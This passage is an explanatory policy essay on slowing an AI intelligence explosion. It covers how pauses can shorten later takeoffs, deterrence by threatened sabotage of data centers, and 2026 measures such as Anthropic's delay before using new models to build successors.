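Growing computing power also affects what happens when a pause ends. The results below come from Gan's equations, in which computing power quadruples every year, and assume that everyone stops at the start of the takeoff and then returns to full speed.

| Length of the pause | Length of the takeoff afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 18 months |
| 1 year | 11 months |
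| 2 years | 6.5 months |
| 5 years | 1 month |

The pauses still delay the end of the takeoff, but they leave much less time to respond once it resumes. If an agreement broke down after five years, countries might have a month to replace it. Coordination would have slowed AI for a while and then caused a faster takeoff. This example probably exaggerates the effect, because the world's supply of AI chips isn't growing that quickly, but slower growth would weaken the effect without eliminating it.

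The AI Futures Project calls such unused computing power "dry tinder". Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that how much danger it adds depends on what would have happened without the pause. If an intelligence explosion was almost certain to kill everyone anyway, making it a hundred times faster adds little danger. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, the pause could cause one.

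The plan addresses this with "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, and its chips would need encrypted messages from China to keep running. If one country broke the deal, the other could destroy the computing power the violator had added since the deal began. This would limit the speed of the next takeoff, but each country would have to let its main rival disable some of its most valuable property. A purely American slowdown needs such measures less, because it would probably last no more than a year.

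### Threats of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a way to restrain rivals without a treaty, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state tries to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, by attacking data centers. A state that expects this has less reason to race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the leading powers are already in roughly this position.

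The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but it has to sabotage an AI project before the project succeeds. The threat of sabotage therefore depends heavily on takeoff speed. Suppose spies take a random amount of time, averaging four months, to discover that a project has passed the halfway point. In Gan's 18-month takeoff, only three months remain after that point, so the spies have a 53% chance of discovering it in time. If nine months remained, the chance would be 89%.

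If there are several projects, spies have to find all of them. If there were three, and spies found each independently, the chance of finding all three in time would be 15% with three months left and 72% with nine months left. Sabotage is easier against a single project in a few large data centers than against many projects that can use rented chips or stolen models.

A large lead gives rivals a stronger reason to attack, because they can't expect to catch up. But it may also make an attack less likely to work, if the leader's AI is good at defending its networks. When the lead is small, rivals can more easily respond by racing. A developer that improves its AI mainly through better software would be especially hard to deter, because there might be no conspicuous new data center to watch.

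The leader could also use sabotage to extend its lead. Timewell's *What Is AI 2040?* lists this as the AI Futures Project's Plan B, in which the United States sabotages China's AI program and uses the additional time for safety work. In Plan C, the leader uses part of its existing lead for that work. Plan B could provide more time than Plan C without China's consent, but China could retaliate, and a later agreement would be much harder to reach.

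### What limits the pace in late 2026

Existing rules mostly concern safety checks and releases. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't limit how fast they improve their models. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that a June order encourages developers to give the US government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days. Newsday describes the arrangement as voluntary and reports that President Trump had objected to an earlier version because he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. Even a compulsory 30-day wait before release wouldn't stop a company from using the model in its own research.

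In September, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from going faster as it did before.

Some companies now say they want limits. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic would support a pause if several leading labs in several countries stopped under the same conditions. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work to prevent risks could keep up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favorably, but he objects to letting the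 industry regulate itself, particularly at the suggestion of the company that is winning.

Amodei went further in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which still rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable but proposes laws that include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. The company also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

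A 14-day wait makes little difference if each generation of models takes three months to build. It would matter more in a very fast takeoff, where each model helps to build the next, because it would limit them to at most 26 generations a year. A 60-day wait would allow six, and a 90-day wait four. The AI Futures Project suggests a much stricter version, in which companies could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. It points out that people who don't expect AI to improve itself rapidly have little reason to object, since the rule would hardly slow the progress they expect.

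Anthropic can extend its own delay, but six weeks is already longer than some recent leads that one American company has held over another. A legal speed limit would also apply to its domestic rivals, but not to developers in China.
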